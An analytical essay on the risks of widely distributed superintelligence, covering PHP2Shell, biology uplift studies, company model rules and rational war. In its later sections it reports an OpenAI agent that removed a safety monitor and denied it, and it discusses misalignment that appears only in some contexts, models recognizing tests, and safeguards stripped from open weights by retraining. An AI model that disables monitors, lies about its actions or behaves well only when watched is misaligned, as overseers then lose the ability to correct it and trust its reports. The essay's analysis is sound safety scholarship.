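The Israeli security company Dream described the most serious attack on record. A suspected Chinese-linked attacker took control of 25 servers, three of them in an environment affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). The attacker began with about 19,000 exposed firewalls, narrowed them to 240 suitable targets and succeeded against roughly one in ten. Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attacker's machines, along with an attack tool that could use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of the attacker's scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. This evidence doesn't show how much of the work AI did, and the attacker might have succeeded without it.

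PHP still had critical flaws after the October patches. On November 19 it patched seven more, one of them left by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Another flaw, reported four days later, reopened the original attack route (Arghire, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, 2026).

In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The lack of mass break-ins doesn't settle this, because the early patches, warnings and closed websites may have prevented them. Whittaker, who had expected a wave of break-ins, credits the coordinated release but also luck, since these particular flaws were hard to exploit.

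### Did wide access help the defenders?

Zuckerberg argues in Meta's essay that widely used open-source systems have proven more secure because more people can find their flaws, fix them and upgrade. He adds that society protects "the long tail of systems", the many small ones that no expert looks after, by giving people cybersecurity capabilities.

PHP is among the most widely used and most open software, but that didn't expose the two flaws for more than a decade. A few skilled teams eventually proved the danger by searching hard with strong tools, and one of them worked for the company that made the models. The discovery is therefore better evidence for giving strong models to capable defenders than for giving everyone the same model at once.

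Events after the patches came out are more encouraging for Zuckerberg, because wide access to the models of October 2026 did not let just anyone break into websites. By then, anyone could compare the old code with the new and ask an AI model to build an attack. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr told SC Media UK that the whole industry had spent nearly a week "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell". Reliable, indiscriminate exploitation still hadn't appeared.

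However, the firm Trail of Bits had built an attack that its chief executive said worked under heavy load on standard configurations. It kept the attack private. So experts could do the task within days, and the public was safer because most people with the AI models of 2026 weren't experts. A user-aligned superintelligence would remove this protection by supplying the expertise itself.

Open models clearly helped in another case that Zuckerberg mentions. In a recent security incident, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, relied on widely available models to patch its flaws. A defender with an open model doesn't have to wait for a host's approval in the middle of an attack. The attacker doesn't have to wait either, so the benefit depends on which side is quicker to use the model.

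### Finding, repairing and installing

AI has sped up the search for software flaws more than the work that follows. In August 2025 the American defense research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems looked for flaws that the organizers had planted in real software. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and repaired 25%. In the final, the systems repaired four in five of the flaws they found, which suggests that writing a patch is no longer the main obstacle.

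A competition can leave out most of what delayed the PHP patch. Nobody in the competition had to decide which users' software might break, persuade distributors to cooperate or keep a secret for ten weeks. Calif and OpenAI took less than two weeks to show how dangerous the PHP flaw was, and defenders then took almost six times as long to release the patch.

AI also creates work for the people who fix flaws. Between July 1 and October 21, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who read every report and try to reproduce it before deciding on it. AI helps them sort the reports, but people still make each decision. Giving a million people an AI that can search for flaws could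 overwhelm such a team unless the AI also got much better at checking its own findings.

Then users have to install the patch. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, used versions so old that PHP's developers no longer fix them, and only 85,000 used the latest versions available before the emergency. The analysis counted visible installations, some of which attackers couldn't have exploited. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

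This delay matters more as attackers speed up. Suppose half of all vulnerable servers never get the patch, and among the rest, the number still unpatched halves every 30 days. If attackers need 90 days to turn the patch into a reliable attack, 56% of the servers are still vulnerable when they finish. If AI cuts their work to three days, 97% are still vulnerable. Installing patches ten times as fast would bring this down to 75%, but even faster patching could not bring it below 50%, because half the servers are never patched.

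AI could help with those servers too, but someone would have to give it permission to change them. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) also notes how many servers run outdated versions, and Alspach's *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) notes that how quickly an organization can respond may depend heavily on its size. A personal superintelligence might look after a small shop's website better than any human the owner could hire, but it won't help a server that its owner has forgotten.

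Firewalls can partly make up for slow patching by recognizing a malicious request and blocking it before it reaches the faulty program. CrowdSec had a firewall rule in place almost four hours before PHP released its fix, and it blocked an attempted attack during that time. One company can protect thousands of sites this way in an afternoon. A few large companies provide much of this protection, which is an argument for some central defense.

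### What decides the balance

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Attackers need to succeed only once, can choose whom to strike and when, and can easily find targets, as Dream's attacker did with the firewalls. Defenders have to keep their systems working and get more people to agree, which is roughly why the PHP repair stalled in 2024.

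The PHP episode also illustrates defenders' advantages. Defenders decide how to arrange their own networks, can watch what happens on them and can put several barriers in an attacker's way. They also outnumber attackers. In PHP's case, competing companies worked together for ten weeks, whereas criminals had little reason to share a working attack with one another.

Lohn concludes that computer security is too varied for a single answer about whether AI will help attackers or defenders. Some of the advantages attackers and defenders have depend on skill, which AI can supply to anyone, but others don't. A model can write a dozen possible repairs for PHP in an hour, but people still have to decide whose software a repair is allowed to break. A superintelligent attacker can't choose how somebody else's network is built. Defenders could hand the tedious work of watching a network to AI on every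 machine they own, which may be one of their largest gains.

The effect also depends on who is attacking and who is defending. Lohn observes that states already have large teams of experts, while terrorists have historically had little technical ability, so an obedient expert would help terrorists more. Among defenders, small organizations have the most to gain because, unlike large firms, they can't pay for security teams around the clock. Wide distribution would help both terrorists and small organizations, and the outcome would depend partly on whether clinics and town councils use their new expert as eagerly as criminals and terrorists do.

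Many researchers argue that cyberattacks have mostly had small, reversible effects, though Lohn notes that this may understate the value of quietly stealing information. This is somewhat reassuring, because a society can learn from hundreds of attacks that it survives. But cyberattacks can in principle cause disasters that are harder to reverse, for instance by disabling hospitals or power plants.

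### Taking attack knowledge out of an open model

If a developer could publish a model that was excellent at everything except attacking computers, the public could have the benefits of open weights without much of the danger. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot tried something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

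The filter thus removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. This is not surprising, because defenders and attackers look for the same mistakes, so a model that understands programs well enough to repair them can work out much of what the filter hid. But the share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If the extra failures were on the most dangerous tasks, the filter did more good than the overall score suggests, but we can't tell from the score alone.

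Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone with enough skill and hardware can now train the missing material back in. Filtering may still stop casual misuse, but it protects much less well against an attacker like the one Dream described, who wrote custom software and planned the operation over several stages.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Patching works because most flaws belong to one program, but nearly all programs rely on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. The companies announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), but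 said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

A serious weakness in a common encryption method would be far harder to repair than a flaw in PHP. Experts would have to agree on a replacement, and then banks, phone makers and governments would have to install it in billions of devices, some of which nobody can update. Even a perfect replacement would not protect encrypted messages that someone copied years ago, because they could read them once the old method failed. The software model's hopeful result, that enough searching eventually leaves attackers with nothing to find, doesn't cover information they have already taken.

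Keeping such findings private works only while few people can make them. Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP flaw on the same day, which shows that independent teams with similar tools can make the same discovery at about the same time. If thousands of people controlled systems that could break an encryption method, one of them would probably publish or sell the result. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser drew a different lesson in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

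Secrecy and immediate publication both pose problems for supporters of wide distribution. Secrecy leaves two companies and a government knowing about weaknesses in everyone else's protection, which is the kind of advantage a monopolist would want. Immediate publication would reveal those weaknesses to every criminal before anyone could replace the weak methods. A period of restricted knowledge is hard to avoid for a flaw this general, and it is important that the period ends with a replacement.

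### Does AI help novices and experts in the laboratory?

In biology, researchers have directly tested how much AI helps people with little training. The gains were large on written and computer-based work and small at the laboratory bench.

*System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with an AI model as well. Those with only the internet scored an average of 25%, compared with 63% for those who also had Claude Opus 4. The groups were small, and a better plan doesn't make someone able to carry it out. But because of the result, Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger protections.

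*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers a wider set of problems that people could solve at a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did better still when they worked alone, so some novices apparently failed to get the best answers from them. Most participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

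The best test of practical work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others (about five).

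With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI had doubled or halved the chance of finishing. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, though this difference could have been chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but they may have helped a little.

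These studies are consistent with each other if beginners lack more than knowledge. Handling living material takes practice, and a chatbot can't detect when someone is doing it wrong. Future systems might use a camera to monitor and correct each movement, or direct automated equipment that needs little human skill. Either would weaken the barrier that kept more than nine in ten participants from finishing.

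There is less controlled evidence about experts. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 model had suggested changes that made a routine, harmless gene-cloning procedure 79 times as efficient in tests with scientists at the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. The test compared versions of the procedure and didn't measure how much sooner an expert would finish a whole project. Still, the result suggests that people who can already do the practical work may gain more than beginners. If so, trained biologists with a grievance would be a concern as well as isolated amateurs.

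More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the evidence for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They judged it uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in computer security. They also noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Those tests did not establish that the models would help, or whether AI would benefit attackers or defenders more in biology.

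### Rare attacks and slow cures

Zuckerberg's point that biological and chemical attacks have been rare, perhaps for lack of profit, deserves weight. Lack of profit would help explain why they are rarer than computer crime. A criminal who locks a hospital's files can demand a ransom and then repeat the attack elsewhere. Someone who releases a disease can't easily sell the cure, might catch the disease and would be hunted by governments around the world.

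But the record also reflects a lack of skill. The laboratory trial is evidence that lack of skill stops a large share of beginners even when they have a laboratory. People who want to kill on a large scale aren't after money, so the absence of profit won't discourage them once AI supplies the skill. An obedient superintelligence could also help them avoid mistakes that have exposed earlier plots.

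Defenders would have the same superintelligence and could design a treatment quickly, but design already takes little of the time needed to produce one. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's design about two days later. American regulators authorized the vaccine in December, more than eleven months after the sequence was published. Instant design would have saved less than 1% of that time. The rest went into testing the vaccine on people and learning to manufacture it.

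Delivery took longer still. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorizations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. An outbreak whose cases double every five days grows a millionfold in 100 days if nothing slows it. A vaccine that arrives after eleven months can save many lives in a pandemic like COVID-19, but it would come too late to stop a fast-spreading, very deadly disease.

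Zuckerberg proposes faster approval of treatments, which would help. Superintelligence might also predict side effects well enough to shorten trials, or design vaccines that small local factories could make. People could prepare other defenses before an attack, such as cleaner indoor air, good masks and testing sewage to detect outbreaks early. These work against many diseases and don't depend on identifying the germ first. Wide access to AI may make them better and cheaper, but someone has to pay for them while the danger is still hypothetical.

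### How the two fields compare

| | Computer security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a repair | 71 days for PHP after researchers had demonstrated an attack | More than eleven months for the first COVID-19 vaccines |
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | Materials, transport and staff for every dose |
| Whom one repair protects | Everyone who installs it, though about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never be patched | Mostly people who get the vaccine, and usually against one disease |
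| Visibility of attacks | Decoy servers record attempts within hours, but quiet thefts can go unnoticed | Preparations can look like ordinary research, and the first sign may be sick patients |
| Motivated attackers | Many, including states, criminals and thrill seekers | Few, judging by the record |

In every row except the last, defenders are better off in computer security than in biology. The number of attackers matters less than it might seem, because computer attackers mostly cause repairable damage, while a single successful biological attacker could kill very many people. Defenders can also learn from repairable failures. For example, the long delay over the first PHP flaw led the security team to start changing how it makes decisions.

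So wide access has a reasonable chance of eventually making computers safer, provided that defenders act on what they find. This argument doesn't apply to biology, where more capability helps an attacker with the hard part, knowing what to do, but helps a defender mostly with a part that was already quick. Spreading one capability while holding back the other would be hard, because a general model contains both, and Moonshot's experiment suggests that a dangerous skill is difficult to remove when it draws on the same understanding as a useful one. Biology may be easier to separate, because fewer ordinary users need detailed help with dangerous germs, but nobody has shown that such a separation would survive in a superintelligence with public weights.

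### From present models to superintelligence

Some of this evidence should remain useful as models improve. Committees will still disagree about repairs, owners will forget old servers, and a trial that has to follow patients for six months will take six months. These limits come from people, institutions and the physical world, so a more intelligent model can only get around them by finding a different method. Evidence that today's models can't do something goes out of date much faster. Moonshot's models went from 33% to 81% on the same hacking test in one step, even with a filter, and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

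Lohn's scale of AI progress has five levels, from the status quo to systems that reach or even break what now look like hard limits. Human experts could have done the PHP audits themselves, but AI helped them do it sooner. The findings in cryptography may be closer to the upper levels, where superintelligence could bring surprises for both attackers and defenders. It might prove most of the world's code secure, as Zuckerberg expects, and end episodes like PHP2Shell. It might also find kinds of attack that current tests don't cover. We have no measurements yet that show which would come first.

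Several years without an attack would not tell us much either. If the true risk of a catastrophic attack using a new kind of model were 50% a year, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in the four years after its release. Even thirty years without an attack would rule out only a yearly risk above roughly 10%, by the usual statistical standard. Computer systems face thousands of attempted attacks a day, enough to show within weeks whether a defense is working. In biology, people will have to judge defenses by testing them in exercises and laboratories, because waiting for enough real attacks to measure the risk would mean suffering the harm the defenses are meant to prevent.

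## Whose orders should a widely held superintelligence follow?

Suppose a man asks his personal superintelligence to find out where his former wife lives. A system that does whatever its user wants will search public records, send her employer a convincing letter and, if that fails, break into her sister's phone. The woman's own superintelligence may protect her devices, but it can't guard everyone who knows her address.

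Suppose instead that the system refuses to find people who are hiding. The woman is safer, but somebody had to write that rule for everyone, and it will sometimes be wrong. Another woman might ask the same question in the same words because she fled a violent husband and wants to know whether he has moved to her town. To help her and refuse the man, the system has to determine which of them is telling the truth. It could check their stories against court records or other people's messages, but then whoever runs it learns a lot about people's private lives.

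Wide distribution makes the problems with both obedience and refusal larger. If the systems simply obey, every new holder is another possible attacker. If they refuse some requests, billions of people have to live with the refusals, and whoever decides what the systems refuse has power over them all.

User alignment also does little for anyone without a system of their own. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) argues that no realistic plan would give every factory-farmed chicken a superintelligent assistant. Small children and people not yet born are in a similar position. They depend on other people's goodwill or on limits that other people's systems obey.

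### Can an agent be private and still expose misuse?

Zuckerberg wants agents to share their users' goals within "legal and safety boundaries". In Meta's essay, he complains that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. The complaint is fair, because few people want an AI company to settle such a question for them. But Zuckerberg doesn't list the boundaries he would keep.

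He comes closest to saying who would draw them when he describes Meta's board, which will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. He says nobody, including himself, should be the sole decision-maker. But he acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company, so the directors would be judging the plans of a man who has enough votes to replace them.

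Zuckerberg also wants personal agents to have a fully private mode, in which neither Meta nor any other provider can see a user's information or give anyone access to it. He wants laboratories to help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems.

The boundaries are compatible with the private mode, because a developer can train an agent to refuse some requests even when nobody is watching. But nobody learns about the refusals, so a user can keep trying. If an agent wrongly helps with 1% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting help at least once. If the company notices and closes the account after five attempts, the chance is about 5%.

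Companies already rely on seeing attempts at misuse. In a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic has "seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse our models for bioweapons". If Anthropic couldn't see those conversations, it would have had to depend on the model's refusals alone.

Zuckerberg compares the private mode to WhatsApp, Meta's encrypted messaging service. But a WhatsApp message has a recipient, who can report a threat to the company or the police. In a private conversation with an agent, only the agent can do that. If it reports its user, the mode isn't fully private, and the agent has acted against the person whose goals it is supposed to share. If it never does, Meta can help the police only with what it knows from outside the conversation, such as who pays for an account and how much computing power it uses.

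So one of the three commitments has to be weakened. The most sensible compromise might be to keep ordinary life fully private but require people to give up some privacy when they want help with a few dangerous subjects, much as buyers of certain chemicals have to identify themselves. Zuckerberg doesn't propose this. Someone would also have to decide which subjects count as dangerous, and an abusive government would be tempted to include political organizing.

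### Rules written by companies

At present, AI companies mostly set the limits themselves. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. When instructions conflict, a model should follow OpenAI first, then the developers who build products on it, then users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which developers and users can't override, from defaults, which they can. A model should refuse to help make a bomb, but it should insult a user who asks for insults, despite a default against abuse. It should also help write a business plan for a tobacco company without demanding an ethical justification.

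OpenAI would presumably want its model to write the school's letter too, so the two companies differ less than Zuckerberg suggests. Both want a few firm limits and a lot of freedom within them.

OpenAI reorganized the Spec in October 2026 around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The model should work out what people want instead of following their words literally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. The description of the highest-level rules now puts more emphasis on not exposing private information or breaking the law, which would cover the man's search for his former wife. OpenAI also moved its rule about controlling side effects down to a level users can override. The model should warn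 a user who is about to make a mistake, but let them make it.

These rules leave most decisions to users and the most serious ones to OpenAI. The company doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But somebody at OpenAI has to decide which requests are too dangerous to fulfill for anyone. Any employee can propose a change to the rules, and a group from across the company approves the final version.

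Some limits may also serve the company more than the public. In its October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) named protecting itself "from legal and reputational harm" as part of one of its three goals. A rule adopted for that reason might protect the company from scandal without making the public any safer.

Publishing the rules makes this power easier to check. OpenAI intended one section of an earlier version of its rules to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request, so that users could look up whether a refusal was deliberate. Outsiders can test models against the published text and object to particular rules, but they can't vote on them or appeal to anyone outside the company.

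Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. A model with good judgment might distinguish the man from the woman who fled better than any rule could. But users can't easily predict how a model will judge, and the people who train it gain subtle influence over millions of decisions.

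One of the constitution's absolute prohibitions is against helping any group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such requests even from Anthropic. If the training works, this restores some of the protection that citizens lose when machines replace soldiers. Outsiders still have to trust the company not to train a different model for its own use.

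Microsoft published its own rules in September, so users who dislike one company's limits can choose another's. That choice is a good way to handle disagreement about school letters but a bad way to prevent a pandemic, because someone trying to start one will choose the most permissive model that is capable enough. Competition may also loosen the rules. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* quotes OpenAI's expectation that developers with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". Limits on catastrophic misuse therefore need to apply to every provider, which usually takes a law.

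### Agents that obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe and three fellow legal scholars propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to be loyal to their users but refuse to break important laws for them. The proposal focuses on high-stakes uses, especially in government, and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Programmers wouldn't have to translate statutes into code, because AI models can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language. The scholars would also have the law place duties directly on AI agents, somewhat as it already does on corporations.

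In the man's case, a law-following agent would refuse to break into the sister's phone, because that is a crime in most countries. It might still search public records, unless it had reason to think he was stalking her.

This approach gives power to legislatures and courts, which citizens in a democracy can influence more than they can an AI company. It also addresses a danger that personal superintelligence leaves open, which is that a president could order an automated army to fire on peaceful protesters. Law-following machines would refuse, as some human soldiers would.

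Having agents follow the law works much less well under a bad government. A dictator can make criticism illegal, and a law-following agent might then refuse to help a dissident print a newspaper. Many reforms began with people who broke unjust laws, and obedient agents would make such reforms harder. Requiring agents to obey only the most basic laws reduces the problem, but somebody has to choose those laws, and agents that operate in several countries need a way to handle conflicts between those countries' laws.

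Laws are also slow and incomplete. Bostrom gives the example of an action that saves each person a little money but ruins civilization if half the world takes it. It would be legal until a legislature noticed the danger. And when a law is ambiguous, an agent may have to act on its own interpretation within seconds, years before a court rules. That interpretation would come largely from whoever trained the model.

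### Rules chosen by the public

Companies could also ask the public what the limits should be. Maginative describes early pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed OpenAI's proposed rules and its models' behavior. The participants weren't representative of the public, but their answers led to some changes. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. Roughly half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles.

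These experiments show that ordinary people can produce usable rules. But the company chooses the participants, frames the questions and decides what to do with the answers, so the experiments don't transfer much power, though a binding vote would transfer more.

But a binding vote would also let a majority impose its values on everyone else. For example, a majority could vote to forbid agents from criticizing a religion. Dickens distinguishes giving many people access to AI from letting a majority decide what one AI should do, and thinks only the first protects individual liberty. This is close to Zuckerberg's argument that no single system can serve people who disagree.

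The objection is much weaker for mass killing. People who disagree about religion, taxes and how to raise children mostly agree that nobody's agent should help start a pandemic, so a rule against it takes very little freedom from them. A public vote, or a law that follows from one, therefore suits a short list of severe harms to other people, and users could continue to decide everything else.

The list of tasks that agents must refuse would be hard to keep short, because the training and monitoring that stop them from designing pathogens could also stop them from helping an opposition party. Several independent hosts, public rules and outside testing would make it harder to add to the list secretly, but a popular government could still add to it openly.

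### Do limits survive when the weights are public?

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can retrain it, and retraining can remove its refusals. Rules set by a company, a court or a vote therefore bind the model only if its safeguards can withstand retraining. Researchers have tried to build such safeguards, with limited success.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented at a 2025 conference, Qi and colleagues reported that leading safeguards could appear strong in one test but fail when the test was changed slightly. Later that year, O'Brien and colleagues got better results in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about dangerous biology from the data before training. Their models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But the models could use dangerous information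 if someone supplied it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that people can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models than from hosted ones.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small by current standards, at about 7 billion parameters, and they lacked the removed knowledge because they couldn't easily rediscover it. A superintelligence might work out that knowledge from the rest of biology, much as Moonshot's model kept most of its hacking skill despite the filter.

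A safeguard in a published model also has to last for as long as people keep copies. Suppose removing it costs $10 million at first, and the cost halves every year as hardware and methods improve. After ten years, removal would cost about $10,000. The publisher can release a better-protected model in the meantime, but can't replace the copies people already have.

Hosted limits can fail too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. But a host can close a gap for all of its users at once, which is the main safety advantage of hosted access over open weights.

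So people who want open weights can't rely on rules inside the model to stop a determined attacker. They have to rely on outside controls, such as limits on dangerous materials and punishment for misuse. Those controls may be enough for most crimes, but not for irreversible harm that someone can do at home.

### If billions trust their agents, is alignment solved?

Zuckerberg reasons from mass adoption of personal agents to solved alignment, and from solved alignment to a safe balance of power.

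The second step fails even if the first is right. The man looking for his former wife would have good reason to trust an agent that faithfully served him. Mass adoption of such agents would show that many people had obedient systems, which is what makes limits necessary.

The first step is doubtful too, because people adopt products that mostly work. Hundreds of millions of people already use OpenAI's models, but OpenAI admits that the models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin reports that a week before the October revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Few customers would have discovered this through ordinary use.

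Ordinary use provides a lot of evidence about ordinary tasks. If a billion people each gave their agents ten tasks a day, the agents would complete about 3.7 trillion tasks in a year. If people could recognize a serious betrayal and saw none, the rate of betrayal on ordinary tasks would very probably be below one in a trillion. But if an agent would misbehave only when it could disable the systems that can shut it down, and no ordinary task gives it that chance, these tasks don't show what it would do. And because billions of agents may run on a few models, many of them could fail in the same way when they got that chance.

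Users can also miss a harm that happens all the time. Suppose an agent is supposed to choose at random between two equally good brands but picks an advertiser's brand 52% of the time. A user who makes 200 such purchases a year would expect about 100 of each, give or take 7 by chance, so they wouldn't notice four extra purchases of the advertiser's brand. The bias would be obvious in records from a million users. But in a fully private mode, nobody could examine those records unless users chose to share them, so the privacy that makes people trust their agents would also make it harder to check whether the agents deserve that trust.

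In its risk report, Anthropic similarly distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behavior generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. The first is much easier to detect through everyday experience. Anthropic acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If they do, good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

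The report also treats Anthropic's internal use of its models as a more likely source of catastrophic harm from misalignment than customers' use. Agents inside the company may work on the next model or on the security systems that protect it. Customers never see this work, so even a billion satisfied customers would provide little evidence about it.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows how hard it is to get better evidence. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but did neither.

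Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they considered Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Users, who see only their own conversations, can't rule out dangerous misalignment if specialists with the internal report couldn't.

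The reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. That reason would not apply to a superintelligence. Before billions of people depend on one, developers would need evidence about what it does when it has a real opportunity to cause great harm.

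## Would many holders of superintelligence deter one another or fight?

Threats can restrain states and large firms because, unlike a lone attacker, they have territory, money and people to lose. Supporters of wide distribution count on this. But governments have often gone to war when they had a great deal to lose. Some of the best explanations of war don't depend on anyone being stupid or cruel, so giving every ruler a superintelligent adviser might not prevent it. Segal warns that companies with superintelligence could also launch cyberattacks or devise new weapons to seize power.

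### The security dilemma

A state that arms to protect itself can frighten its neighbor into arming too, which leaves both less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether rivals can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
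|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can't tell the difference** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors, and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but states can often be safe without threatening one another much |
| **Rivals can tell the difference** | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can arm differently, and an aggressor's preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

Missiles on submarines can destroy cities in retaliation, but they are little use for finding and sinking the other side's submarines. Each side can therefore build more of them without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

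Superintelligence probably belongs in the top row, because the same data center can be used to design vaccines or plan an invasion, and a foreign observer would see the same building using the same amount of electricity in either case.

Leaders' beliefs about military technology also affect whether they fight. Before 1914, European leaders thought attack had a big advantage. Jervis argued that the technology favored defense, and that France and Germany could both have made themselves secure. A superintelligent adviser might have told them so. But accurate advice would not reassure leaders if the truth were alarming. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their nuclear forces were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

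### Why rational rivals fight

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there should be a peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops rational leaders from finding it. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his answers to superintelligence, using the example of a hypothetical Strongland that has an 80% chance of beating Weakville.

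Suppose Strongland and Weakville both want land worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it. Strongland can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, and Weakville 20 − 10 = 10. Any deal that gives Strongland between 70 and 90, and Weakville the rest, is better for both than war.

**Private information** can prevent the deal. If Weakville thinks it has an even chance of winning, it expects 40 from a war, so it won't give up more than 60, but Strongland wants at least 70. Neither can trust what the other says about its strength, because each gains by exaggerating. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same fighter planes over a parade more than once to make its air force look bigger.

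Superintelligent advisers could estimate a rival's strength better than today's intelligence agencies do, but they would also help their own side bluff. The LessWrong post notes that satellites can reveal a data center but not the algorithms running in it. It also expresses hope that AI will make lie detection much more reliable, so that leaders could prove they mean what they say. Honest disclosure can still backfire if a state learns that it is further behind than it thought.

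**Inability to commit** is a worse problem. Suppose Weakville will have superintelligence in a year, raising its chance of winning a war from 20% to 95%. It could then expect 85 from a war, so it would never concede more than 15. Strongland can get 70 by attacking today. Weakville would gladly promise Strongland 75 next year, since a war now would leave Weakville with only 10. But next year Weakville will have no reason to keep the promise, so Strongland attacks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Hammond and colleagues, mentions a similar theory that Germany fought the First World War partly because it feared Russia's growing power.

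Better advice wouldn't solve this, because both sides already understand the situation perfectly. Superintelligence would help only if it could make promises binding. The LessWrong post suggests a system that refuses to help its own country disempower others. This is close to Forethought's fallback for middle powers and just as hard to verify.

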